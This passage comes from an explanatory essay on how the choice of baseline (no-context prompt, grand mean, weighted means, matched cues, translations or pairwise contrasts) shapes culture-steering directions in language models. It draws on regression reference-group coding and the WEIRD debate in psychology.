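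Khanuja and colleagues kept the countries with at least 500 assertions in CANDLE, rather than choosing a balanced set. CANDLE is built from C4, a large collection of English-language web pages. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages are hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found a similar pattern in five collections of web text, with most of the pages from outside the United States hosted in other English-speaking countries. Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, but it is unlikely to explain differences this large by itself. The 500-assertion threshold therefore selects countries that English-language websites often write about.

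### Counting countries, regions or people

Different weights would change the grand mean without any new data. A weighted version is

$$g_w = \sum_c w_c\, m_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

The table shows four weightings of the same 22 labels. The regions are the English-speaking countries, continental Europe with Russia, East Asia, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East with Egypt, and Latin America. The population figures are approximate.

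| What counts equally | Share of the English-speaking countries | Largest share of any other country |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 22 labels | 32% | 4.5% (all equal) |
| Each country, with England and Scotland merged into the UK | 25% | 5% (all equal) |
| Each of six regions | 17% | 17% (Mexico) |
| Each person | about 11% | about 33% (India) |

Weighting every label equally assumes that each one is a separate culture and that all of them matter equally. The list breaks the first assumption because it includes both the United Kingdom and two of its parts. In its education statistics for mostly wealthy countries, the OECD handles this by averaging a country's separately reported regions into one value before computing the international average.

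Merging the British labels still leaves subtler double counting. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, point out that nations resemble each other because of proximity and shared cultural ancestry, so studies that treat them as independent find too many false correlations. They are concerned with statistical tests, but the resemblance also affects an average, because Australia and Canada add less new information than two unrelated countries would.

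Weighting by region deals with this by treating related countries as one group. It assumes that the regions can be drawn sensibly, and the results depend on where the boundaries are. Mexico represents all of Latin America and gets as much weight as China, Japan and South Korea together. Moving Egypt from the Middle East to Africa would raise its weight from under 6% to 14%.

Weighting by population makes each person count equally. At a Carnegie Endowment (2005) discussion of global inequality, the economist Branko Milanovic distinguished between two of his measures, one that counts every nation once and one that weights nations by population. The weighted measure still uses a single average for everyone in a country. A population-weighted grand mean has the same limit, because it treats all 1.4 billion Indians as identical to the Indian average. India and China would also supply about two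 thirds of the baseline, so the directions for smaller countries would largely measure their distance from those two.

These averages suit different comparisons. The OECD describes its equal-country average as a way to compare a country with a typical one. It also publishes a total, which in its tests of 15-year-olds weights each member country by the number enrolled in school. For a culture direction, researchers could weight countries equally to find how Turkey differs from other countries, or by population to find how life in Turkey differs from most people's lives. Weighting every label in a dataset equally doesn't suit either purpose very well. No weighting can include Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia, because they have no culture mean.

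### An outsider's view inside the culture means

The texts themselves can be biased, and changing the weights won't fix that. CANDLE, introduced in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022), starts from English sentences that name the country, but people seldom need to name the country they live in when they write about their own breakfast. It also ranks groups of similar assertions partly by distinctiveness, to favour statements that set a country apart. About half of the assertions about places concern food and drink.

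Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of CANDLE with GPT-3 shows that CANDLE favours assertions specific to a culture. On Chinese clothing, CANDLE's examples include red wedding dresses and the rule that only the emperor could wear yellow. GPT-3's include jeans, T-shirts and winter coats, which Nguyen and colleagues count as a weakness because they are not specific to China. But everyday clothes may be more useful examples for a direction meant to make a model answer as a Chinese person would. Khanuja and colleagues sampled CANDLE at random instead of taking the top-ranked assertions, which should reduce the effect of the ranking but not the effect of how CANDLE finds its sentences.

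The half written by GPT-4.1 has a similar slant. Its instructions allow only lesser-known facts, and their examples of good assertions include that tipping in restaurants is rude, that people take off their shoes before entering a home, and that slurping noodles shows appreciation. These are worth stating mainly to a reader who tips, keeps their shoes on and eats quietly, so the sentences already contain a comparison with America before anyone subtracts a baseline. Gemini's check doesn't correct this, because an assertion can be true and still describe a country from an outsider's point of view.

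*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) measured this tendency in language models. Five models wrote interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries, and a separate model judged whether the reporter seemed to belong to the culture. GPT-4o wrote the reporter as an outsider in 6.5% of the American interviews, 42% of the Chinese, 51% of the Indian, 57% of the Mexican and 62% of the Russian ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Khanuja and colleagues steered, the figures ranged from 16% for the United States to 94% for Papua New Guinea. The words most typical of American interviews included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those for China included "piety" and "lantern". The use of English wouldn't fully explain these results, because a reporter who writes in English is about as likely to be a foreigner in China as in Russia, and because the language wouldn't account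 for words like "lantern".

Centring can't remove this slant because it isn't the same for every country. Write each culture mean as $m_c = t_c + o_c$, where $t_c$ is what a fair sample of insiders' texts would give and $o_c$ is the distortion from an outsider's view. With bars for averages over the cultures,

$$m_c - g = (t_c - \bar t\,) + (o_c - \bar o)$$

If every country had the same distortion, the second bracket would be zero. Suppose instead that the 15 countries outside the English-speaking group all have a distortion $e$, meaning "quaint and traditional", and the other seven have none. Then $\bar o$ is $0.68e$. The Turkish direction keeps $0.32e$, and the American direction gains $-0.68e$, so it partly means "modern and unremarkable". The distortions in the two directions still differ by $e$, as they would with any other baseline.

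The steered texts from Gemma-2-9B look much like this. When steered towards India, the model reviewed a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" that engages the soul. When the prompt also named India, it reviewed a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna. Its story about an Egyptian boy with a kite, written with both steering and the country's name, had hieroglyphs, the god Horus and a narrator called Ka-Ra. The judges gave the flute review 8 out of 10 for faithfulness and the Egyptian story 6. They gave 5 to a story about a boy called Youssef that Gemma wrote without steering. So the judges may share the outsider's view, and a preference for rare details would reward it further. The features for Russia are mostly about sanctions and international relations, which English-language news tends to focus on when covering the country. Khanuja and colleagues also note this and suggest that it reflects the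 model's training data.

### A culture nobody has

Even with balanced weights and texts by insiders, the grand mean would not describe any real culture. In the three-country example, it consists of a little rice, a little baseball and a little tea. Averaging countries that bow with countries that shake hands gives a point between the two that matches no society's way of greeting people. The grand mean is a useful reference point, but there is no special reason to consider it neutral, and a model steered to it wouldn't necessarily produce text free of culture.

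The grand mean $g$ also depends on which cultures are included. Adding a culture with mean $x$ to $k$ others moves $g$ by $(x-g)/(k+1)$ and shifts every existing direction by the same amount the opposite way. One addition has only a small effect on a set of 22 countries but can have a large effect on a set of four. In the four-culture example, leaving out A changes the cosine between B and C from −0.60 to −1, although the means of B and C stay the same. A Turkish direction therefore measures something different in a study of five countries than in a study of 22, and a reader needs the full list of countries and their weights to interpret either one.

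## How have social scientists handled the choice of a reference group?

Social scientists face the same choice when they compare groups of people in a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome such as income from other facts about a person. If the only other fact is which of $k$ groups the person belongs to, the equation for group $m$ is

$$\bar y_m = a + b_m$$

Here $\bar y_m$ is the group's average outcome, $a$ is a constant shared by all groups, and $b_m$ is the group's coefficient. There are $k$ averages but $k+1$ unknowns, so adding 5 to $a$ and subtracting 5 from every $b_m$ changes no prediction. As with the culture probe, the data determine only the differences between groups, so the researcher has to add a rule to fix the values of $a$ and each $b_m$.

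### Three codings of the same data

Dummy coding sets one group's coefficient to zero, so the other coefficients measure each group's distance from this omitted group, or reference group. Effect coding makes the coefficients sum to zero, so each one measures a group's distance from the grand mean, the average of the group means. Weighted effect coding makes the coefficients sum to zero after each is multiplied by its group's size, so the baseline is the sample mean, the average over everyone in the data.

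te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016), in *When size matters*, applied all three codings to the body mass index (BMI) of 3,314 Dutch adults with three levels of education. The numbers in brackets are t values, which divide a coefficient by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The study counts values beyond 1.65 as statistically significant, a more lenient cut-off than the usual 1.96.

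| Education | People | Average BMI | Dummy coding | Effect coding | Weighted effect coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 698 | 26.15 | 0 (reference) | 1.00 (9.44) | 1.17 (9.27) |
| Middle | 1,419 | 24.98 | −1.17 (−6.74) | −0.16 (−1.82) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| High | 1,197 | 24.30 | −1.85 (−10.36) | −0.84 (−9.12) | −0.68 (−7.87) |
| Baseline | | | 26.15 | 25.14 | 24.98 |

Adding the baseline to the coefficients gives the same three averages in every column, apart from rounding. Education explains 3.1% of the variation in BMI under all three codings, and the gap between the low and high groups is always about 1.85. But the result for the middle group ranges from clearly significant to exactly zero, depending on the coding, because each test compares that group with a different baseline. People with a middle level of education have a lower BMI than people with little education, and the same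 BMI as the average Dutch adult in the sample.

The grand mean and the sample mean are close here, but they can be far apart when the groups differ a lot in size. In another example from te Grotenhuis and colleagues, three groups average 2, 3 and 10. The grand mean is 5, but if 80% of the people are in the third group and 10% in each of the others, the sample mean is 8.5.

### White people and men as the usual reference

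Dummy coding can use any group as the reference group. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, checked which groups sociologists use in practice by going through several years of tables in two leading journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of 132 tables with a variable for race in the United States, 92% used a reference group that included White people. Of 230 tables with a variable for gender, 76% used men. Only about half of the race tables and a fifth of the gender tables stated the reference group. If a table just had a row labelled "female", Johfre and Freese had to assume that it meant "compared with men".

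One of Johfre and Freese's two objections to the habit of using the dominant group as the reference group is that it presents that group as the normal case and everyone else as a deviation. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern of marked and unmarked groups in models' descriptions of people. As evidence of harm, Johfre and Freese cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased stereotyping because it made boys the standard. The experiment is only indirect evidence about regression tables, whose readers are mostly other researchers.

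Their other reason is practical. A table with White people as the reference shows how Black and Latino respondents each differ from White respondents, with margins of error. Readers can subtract to compare Black with Latino respondents, but they usually can't work out the margin of error for that comparison. If the model also lets the effect of gender vary by race, the table may list the average for White men directly, while readers have to add several numbers to get the average for Black women. The results are therefore hardest to work out for the groups much of this research is about.

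Johfre and Freese suggest comparing each group with the overall mean, or with the mean of everyone else. In their example, a survey asked Americans to rate their own social position from 1 to 10. Black respondents rated themselves significantly higher than Latino respondents did, by 0.380, but were only 0.005 above the overall mean, which is not a significant difference. White respondents were 0.099 above the overall mean and 0.280 above the mean of everyone else. The second figure is nearly three times the first because White respondents make up about 65% of the sample and so pull the overall mean towards their own. The ratio is $1/(1-w_c)$, where $w_c$ is the group's share of the sample, and the same factor relates Khanuja and colleagues' steering baseline to a weighted grand mean.

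In *Non-White, No More*, Mayhew and Simonoff (2015) address a similar argument to researchers who study American higher education. They object to sentences that begin "When compared to White students" because these make White students' experience the norm for interpreting everyone else's. They recommend effect coding, which compares each group with an overall level and gives White students a coefficient too. They consider it suitable for any variable without a natural reference group, such as a student's major. Culture also seems to lack a natural reference group.

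An overall average still depends on who is included. A post by the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE, 2023), which cites Mayhew and Simonoff, describes effect coding as a comparison with the sample average. Unless the groups are equal in size, this is true only of weighted effect coding. At a university where most students are White, the sample mean will be close to the White mean, so the weighted version still compares each group largely with White students. The unweighted version avoids this by giving each group's mean equal weight, but 20 students from one group then count as much as 2,000 from another.

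### The case for an omitted group

An omitted group gives a definite comparison. Readers can easily understand "1.17 points lower than people with little education," but "0.16 points below the average of three education levels" needs some explanation, and few readers would want to know that figure.

Johfre and Freese accept using a group as the reference when it really is the starting point for the comparison. The clearest case is the control group of an experiment, since the researcher wants to know what the treatment changed. They also recommend married people as the reference for studying divorced, widowed and never-married people, because each of those states is defined in relation to marriage. For race, they advise using the group with the lowest predicted value, so that all the coefficients are positive. This avoids always choosing White people, but the reference can then change from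 one table to the next.

A comparison with one group also stays the same when other groups join or leave the study. If three groups average 2, 3 and 10, the second is 2 below the grand mean, but it would be 0.5 above the grand mean without the third group. Its difference from the first group is 1 either way. A researcher who wants results that other studies can reuse might reasonably prefer the fixed comparison, even if the choice of group is somewhat arbitrary.

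### When the choice changes the estimates

In an ordinary regression, the choice of reference group changes only how the results read. It can change the results if the method uses shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Kowal and Lee (2026), in *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions*, point out that under dummy coding a coefficient of zero means "the same as the reference group". Shrinkage therefore pulls every other group's estimate towards the reference group's.

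Suppose, as a simplification, that shrinkage halves the BMI coefficients and leaves the baselines alone. With dummy coding, the estimates for low, middle and high education become 26.15, 25.6 and 25.2. With effect coding, they become 25.6, 25.1 and 24.7. Although the data are the same, dummy coding pulls the estimates towards the one for low education, while effect coding pulls them towards the grand mean.

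The usual assumptions for this kind of model also treat the groups unequally before any data come in. They make the expected squared difference between two non-reference groups twice that between either group and the reference. When White people are the reference group, this amounts to assuming that Black and Latino people are each more like White people than like each other. Kowal and Lee accept shrinkage towards a control group, but otherwise prefer shrinkage towards an average weighted by group size, which performed better in their simulations.

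### From a reference group to a reference country

Psychologists have had a similar argument about countries. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of the people studied were from the United States and 96% were from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Researchers still tended to describe their results as facts about people in general. Henrich and colleagues popularised the acronym WEIRD for these populations and argued that they are also outliers. In a 2009 draft, they give the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, the strongest effect in 16 societies, while San foragers in the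 Kalahari were not fooled.

*Weirdness is In the Eye of the Beholder* (2010), a published reply, agrees that psychology relies too heavily on WEIRD samples but doubts that WEIRD people are so unusual. It argues that the first population psychologists studied is unlikely to also be the most extreme of a thousand, and that WEIRD people more likely look extreme because researchers kept the tests that worked well at home. Jokes chosen because American students laugh at them will seem less funny elsewhere, which makes Americans look unusually quick to laugh. If psychology had begun with Chinese rice farmers studying their own community, the farmers would now be the outliers.

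The first population studied was not a random pick, which weakens the coincidence argument. Rich countries with many universities were likely to produce the first psychologists, and their wealth and universities may also make them unusual. The argument about tests is stronger, and it also applies to culture directions. If a researcher writes prompts about topics that distinguish Americans from others, America may look extreme under any baseline, including the grand mean.

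Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, let the researcher choose the reference country. They used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and behaviour. Their measure of cultural distance comes from genetics:

$$F_{ST} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

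The numerator is the variation between two countries' answers and the denominator is the total variation. The distance is 0 if both countries give the same mix of answers, and 1 if each is unanimous but they disagree. They averaged it over the questions and published two scales, one from the United States and one from China:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
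| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Turkey | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Vietnam is one of the farthest countries from the United States and the closest to China. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from both, but the distance between them is 0.261, more than the distance between Egypt and the United States. Two countries' distances from one reference, or even two, therefore don't show how far they are from each other.

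Their online tool accepts any country as the reference, but later studies have often kept the United States. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a review of organisational research, uses distance from the United States to measure how WEIRD a country is, partly because most of its samples are American. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculates the distances with newer survey data and again measures them from the United States. But distance from the United States is a poor measure of WEIRDness, because it makes Zambia and India more WEIRD than Sweden and Norway, which are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that countries usually classed as WEIRD can be far apart culturally.

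### Measuring answers against a country's own average

Survey researchers sometimes subtract a different average for each country. They do this because people in different cultures use rating scales differently. *From happiness to meaning*, a review of research on well-being, notes systematic differences in how people use the scale, how readily they agree with any statement, and how much they answer to make a good impression. Within-culture standardisation tries to remove such habits by comparing each answer with the same culture's answers to the other questions:

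$$z_{cj} = \frac{x_{cj} - \bar x_c}{s_c}$$

Here $x_{cj}$ is culture $c$'s average answer to question $j$, $\bar x_c$ is its average over all questions, and $s_c$ is the spread of its answers across them. Some researchers subtract $\bar x_c$ but don't divide by $s_c$.

Suppose one country rates the importance of family, work and religion at 9, 8 and 7, and another rates them at 7, 6 and 5. Subtracting each country's average rating leaves both with 1, 0 and −1. This is the right result if people in the first country just prefer high numbers, but if they really care more about all three, subtraction removes a real difference. Then dividing by the spread of each country's ratings carries a similar risk, because ratings of 9, 5 and 1 become identical to ratings of 6, 5 and 4, even if the first country's priorities really are sharper. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.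 Asking some questions in both a positive and a negative form would help, since a person who agrees with both probably has a habit of agreeing.

Muthukrishna and colleagues reduced the same problem by merging answers. They counted "very important" and "rather important" as one answer, and "not very important" and "not at all important" as another. This removes the effect of a preference for strong wording, but two countries would look identical on this question if everyone in one called family "very important" and everyone in the other called it "rather important". They acknowledge that they cannot separate stronger beliefs from a more emphatic way of answering, so some true distances may be larger than they report.

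Veselovsky and colleagues' translated vectors, which cancel the effect of the language, carry a similar risk. For Turkey, they also lose any cultural content that the Turkish language brings out by itself.

### What carries over to activations

The same algebra applies to activations. Subtracting the American culture mean is dummy coding with America omitted, subtracting the grand mean is effect coding, and subtracting a weighted grand mean is weighted effect coding. Kowal and Lee's warning also applies. If a researcher trains a culture probe with the American weights fixed at zero and penalises the size of the others, the penalty pulls every other culture's weights towards America's. Because BMI is a single number, a new baseline can change only the size and sign of a coefficient, but an activation has thousands of numbers, so a new baseline can also change what content the direction represents.

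The no-context prompt is more like a control group than one of the groups being compared, so it doesn't match any of the three codings. Johfre and Freese describe control groups as receiving either the most neutral treatment or none at all. The no-context prompt is "no treatment", but the evidence about models' defaults suggests that it isn't neutral. Comparing Veselovsky and colleagues' prompts with and without "I live in Turkey" is therefore a reasonable way to measure what that statement changes in the model, but a more doubtful way to identify what is distinctively Turkish.

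The main difference is that the 698 people with little education are real, and their share of the sample roughly matches their share of the Dutch population. A model's culture mean comes from prompts that a researcher chose, so the number of prompts about Turkey reflects a decision about the dataset. Weighting cultures by their number of prompts is therefore not comparable in meaning to weighting groups by their number of people.

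Statistical significance also means something different for a language model than for a survey. Surveying more Finns gives a better estimate of what Finns think, whereas adding prompts about Finland gives a better estimate of how the model represents Finland. That representation may still be wrong, as it was when Tao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as a Finn. To find out whether a culture mean resembles the actual culture, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as survey answers from people who live in the country.

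## What other baselines are there, and what does each one compare?

The meaning of a Turkish direction depends on which baseline a researcher subtracts, even if the Turkish texts stay the same. Besides no-context prompts and the full list of cultures, the baseline can be ordinary text, prompts with a matching cue, opposite answers to the same question, translations, or texts about one other culture. Two more recent methods do more than subtract an average.

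### The average of general text

Mean-centring, the method of Jorgensen and colleagues, subtracts the average activation over a sample of the model's training text. This average estimates the offset that all activations share, and the estimate is accurate only if everything else in the text averages to zero.

For a story genre this is a fair approximation, because fantasy makes up very little of the web. Cultural content is much more common and much less evenly spread. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of the training text reflects culture $k$, whose typical content adds $t_k$ to an activation. The training average is then the offset plus $\sum_k p_k t_k$, and the Turkish direction becomes

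$$t_{\text{Turkey}} - \sum_k p_k t_k$$

The baseline is now a grand mean whose weights come from the corpus. In the four-culture example, if half of a corpus's cultural content belonged to the home culture A, the effect would be the same as counting A three times in the grand mean, ignoring the marking cue. A weight of one half is plausible for American content in a corpus like C4, where about half of the sampled pages are on American servers.

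General text also differs from texts about culture in ways unrelated to any country. It includes product pages, match reports and forum arguments, so directions measured from it may all share a tendency to describe customs. If the culture texts are questions, the directions may also share a tendency towards questions. In practice, researchers who use Gemma or Llama have to substitute a public corpus, whose mix of text may differ, because the developers have not released the models' training text.

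The evidence for mean-centring comes from other kinds of concept. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments while steering it with the average activation over a set of affectionate texts. The continuations were less toxic and more positive when they first subtracted the average over the training data. Mean-centring also did better than the older method of contrasting "Love" with "Hate". An opposite therefore isn't always the better baseline, even for a concept that has one, although mean-centring used a whole collection of texts in this comparison and the older method used a single pair of words. In GPT-J-6B, most of the accuracy gained from mean-centring at layer 15 came from two of the six tasks, naming a country's capital and translating English into French.

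### A baseline with the same cue

A matched cue gives the baseline prompts a sentence of the same form as "I live in Turkey", such as "I live in the United States" or "I live in a country". Every prompt then has a speaker who says where they live, so subtracting the baseline cancels that shared feature. If naming a home country leads the model to explain local customs, a matched cue should cancel much of that tendency too.

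If the baseline is "I live in the United States", the direction compares Turkey with America. This baseline would probably be more American than a no-context prompt in Gemma2-9b-it, because Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the United States made the model's answers much more American. Stating the reference explicitly also keeps readers from mistaking it for a neutral point.

"I live in a country" doesn't name a country, so the model may assume its unmarked default. If it does in the four-culture example, the baseline becomes A's own mean, and the directions for B and C stay almost as similar to each other as with the no-context baseline. The model might also react to the oddness of the sentence, since almost everyone lives in a country. A more natural sentence, such as "I've lived here all my life", might avoid this.

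Neither version cancels the name "Turkey" and its associations. Cancelling them would require a baseline that also contains the name, such as "I'm changing planes in Turkey". The direction would then compare living in Turkey with mentioning it. That may remove too much, since any mention of Turkey is likely to activate some of the Turkish content that the researcher wants to keep.

### Opposite answers to the same dilemma

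A value such as religiosity has two ends, so a researcher can subtract one end from the other without naming any country. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* does this for both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote English dilemmas based on the ten survey questions behind the map, and the researchers kept 600 of them, set in families, workplaces and legal situations. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the options are to support or oppose the change.

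The researchers used half of the dilemmas to extract the directions. They ran each of these situations through the model twice, once with the secular option and once with the traditional one, and averaged the differences in activation. Both runs include the company, the holidays and the English language, so these cancel out.

The researchers used country data only to choose the steering strength. For each of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, they picked the strength that brought the model closest to the country's position in human survey data. Unless the prompt also describes the country, steering towards Vietnam therefore differs from steering towards Denmark only in how strongly it applies the same directions.

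Two directions could place a model anywhere on a map with two axes if each moved it along its own axis only. To see whether they do, the study divides the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that steering on one axis leaves the other alone, and a ratio of 1 means that the model moves equally far on both. The other half of the dilemmas gave these results:

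| Model | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The paths for the two axes nearly overlap on the map, so the two directions together give little more control than one. They can make a model more secular and more self-expressive, or less of both, but they can't easily move it to the position of a country that is secular and survival-oriented.

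An earlier version of the work, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), reported ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 and treated them as a sign that the models had learned how human values fit together. The extended study says only that the coupling need not be an artefact. In human surveys, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries. If both have the same spread, a country that is one unit higher on one axis is on average about half a unit higher on the other. The models' coupling looks stronger, but the ratio depends on the map's units, so it isn't directly comparable with the survey figure.

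Another possible cause is that Gemini wrote the secular and self-expressive options in a similar liberal tone, whatever the topic, which both directions would then include. Either way, northern European countries score highest on both axes, so a direction can still mean "more Danish" even if it names no country.

The choice of axes and dilemmas thus takes the place of the baseline. Somebody has to decide that religion and obedience belong on one scale, and that a company's holiday policy is a fair test of it. The researchers checked the dilemmas by giving 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. For six of the ten questions, the survey answers significantly predicted the choices. The test may have missed a real link for the other four because there were so few respondents, but some of the dilemmas may also measure something different in Vietnam.

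In the matched-cue version, the researchers put the same country profile, written from survey averages, before both options and then subtracted one activation from the other. If the profile shifts both activations equally, the shift cancels and the direction doesn't change. In Llama and Gemma, the directions made with and without the profile brought the models to similar positions on the map. In Qwen, they produced different paths for each country. The difference between secular and traditional in Qwen therefore seems to depend on whose values are in question, which a single direction for all countries would miss.

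Combining steering with a country profile brought all three models closer to the survey positions, on average, than using either alone. With both, the overall ratio fell to 0.53 in Llama but only to 0.74 in Qwen and 0.73 in Gemma.

### Opposite people from the same country

A researcher could also, in principle, use opposite kinds of people, subtracting prompts for a secular person in Turkey from prompts for a religious one. This would cancel out the country and everything else the two people share, such as Turkish food. The resulting direction would compare a more typical resident with a less typical one, which is useful for studying disagreement within a country but not for making a model more Turkish.

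The steering control in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* is close to this design, but its opposite prompts leave out the country. The result also depends on how the model interprets "the opposite values". If it interprets the opposite of a religious Turk as a secular American, the American default returns as the negative pole.

The test covered 20 countries and used dilemmas, in each country's own language, about whom a self-driving car should spare. Human answers to the same kind of dilemma gave each country a list of six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. The score is the distance between the model's list and the country's, so lower is better. Phi-4 scored 0.454 without steering and 0.430 with it. The paper's own method, which combines the model's answers under four personas per country, scored 0.346.

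An improvement of 0.024 is small, and it may have nothing to do with culture. In the same paper, Phi-4's score falls to 0.420 when all its preferences are divided by three before being converted to probabilities. This makes the model less sure of every choice and adds no information about any country. A steering vector that only made the model less decisive could therefore look like a successful cultural direction on this measure. The researchers used one layer and one strength for the control, and they note that a wider search might have improved it.

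### One language against others

Language directions come from parallel translations. Because every language has the same sentences, the topics cancel and the difference in language remains. Researchers have used either English or the average of the other languages as the baseline.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use English as the baseline in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They built vectors for nine other languages, with 260 examples per language, in four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, two Llama-3.1 and two Qwen2.5. All nine vectors share a component that means "not English", just as culture directions can share one that means "not American". The shared component does little harm when the goal is to switch a model from English to another language, which the vectors did well at suitable layers and strengths. They worked best in the earlier layers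 tested and hardly at all in the latest ones.

By contrast, Veselovsky and colleagues' culture vectors worked in the middle layers of Gemma2-9b-it. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that choosing a language and choosing a local answer happen at least partly in different layers.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* describes a system that, for each language, subtracts the average of all the other languages, using up to 1,000 sentences per language. By the same algebra as for cultures, the resulting directions are parallel to those measured from the grand mean of the languages, so English has no special position. The average can still be skewed towards one language family if the list includes many of its languages.

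The system was an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge. With Qwen2.5-72B, it answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came seventh of 17 teams. The prompt also named the region, so this score is weak evidence of the vectors' effect. In later tests across several models, steering added at most 1.5 percentage points for any single region, and average gains were below half a point. Random vectors had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-72B, while the effects of the language vectors varied more and included some clear losses.

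The weak results don't show that the average of the other languages is a bad baseline, because Veselovsky and colleagues' language vectors used English as the baseline and also helped much less than vectors made by naming a country. Translation keeps the content of a sentence fixed, so a text about a village wedding in Anatolia and its English version differ in language but hardly at all in the customs they describe. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes most of the culture, whichever language or average of languages serves as the baseline.

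### One culture against another

The simplest comparison uses only two culture means. Subtracting the Greek mean from the Turkish mean gives a direction that doesn't change when other countries are added to the study or removed from it. No default is involved unless one of the two countries is close to it. The comparison is also easy to understand, because it measures what the model represents differently about Turkey and Greece.

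The contrast between Turkey and Greece covers only that pair. Olive oil, strong coffee and long summers are in both countries' means, so they cancel, while religion and language remain. A contrast with Japan would keep olive oil in the Turkish direction. Pairwise contrasts therefore give Turkey a separate direction for each partner country, and 22 countries have 231 pairs. These contrasts are not independent, since adding the Turkey-Greece contrast to the Greece-Japan contrast gives the Turkey-Japan contrast.

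Averaging Turkey's pairwise contrasts with all the other cultures gives the Turkish mean minus the mean of the others, which is parallel to Turkey's direction from the grand mean. That direction summarizes all the pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show how they differ. Egypt and Turkey, for example, shared characteristic features in Khanuja and colleagues' study, so the contrast between the two would probably look quite different from either country's direction from the grand mean.

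A contrast between two similar cultures is also noisier than a direction measured from the grand mean. Suppose each culture mean has independent sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two means then has a noise variance of $2\sigma^2$, while a direction measured from the grand mean of $k$ cultures has $(1 - 1/k)\sigma^2$. With 22 cultures, the pairwise contrast has about twice the noise variance. Close neighbours such as Canada and the United States also differ less, so the contrast needs more texts. If the prompts for the two countries differ in topic, that difference will also make up a larger part of the result.

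### Using the spread as well as the averages

A difference of means ignores how much the texts vary around each mean. The method of Xenos and colleagues starts from the grand mean $g$ and then uses this variation to discard part of the direction. For each class $c$, which could be a concept or a culture, they compute a matrix

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(h_{c,i} - g)(h_{c,i} - g)^{\top}$$

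For any line through activation space, this matrix gives the average squared distance of the class's texts from the grand mean along that line. The distance is large if the texts vary a lot or if their mean is far from $g$. For a target class $t$, Xenos and colleagues then compute

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{k-1}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c$$

The number $r$ sets how much a line is penalized for spread in the other classes. The method keeps the lines with the highest values in $A_t$ (its leading eigenvectors) and projects $m_t - g$ onto them, which removes the rest of the direction.

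They have not applied this method to cultures, but we can work out what it would do to Khanuja and colleagues' list. Suppose English-speaking countries differ from the others along one line, with the seven English-speaking labels at 1.5 and the other 15 at −0.7, so that the grand mean is 0. Suppose also that there is no variation within countries. Turkey's squared distance from the grand mean is 0.49, while the average for the other 21 labels is 1.08. With $r = 1$, the value in $A_t$ is negative, so the method would drop "not English-speaking" from the Turkish direction, whereas subtracting the grand mean alone would leave it in.

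For the United States, the squared distance is 2.25 and the average for the others is 0.99. The American direction would keep this component at $r = 1$ but lose it at $r = 3$, leaving mainly what separates the United States from Canada, Britain and Australia. The list of cultures therefore determines both the grand mean and what counts as unwanted spread. A high $r$ can also delete real features of a culture just because its neighbours share them.

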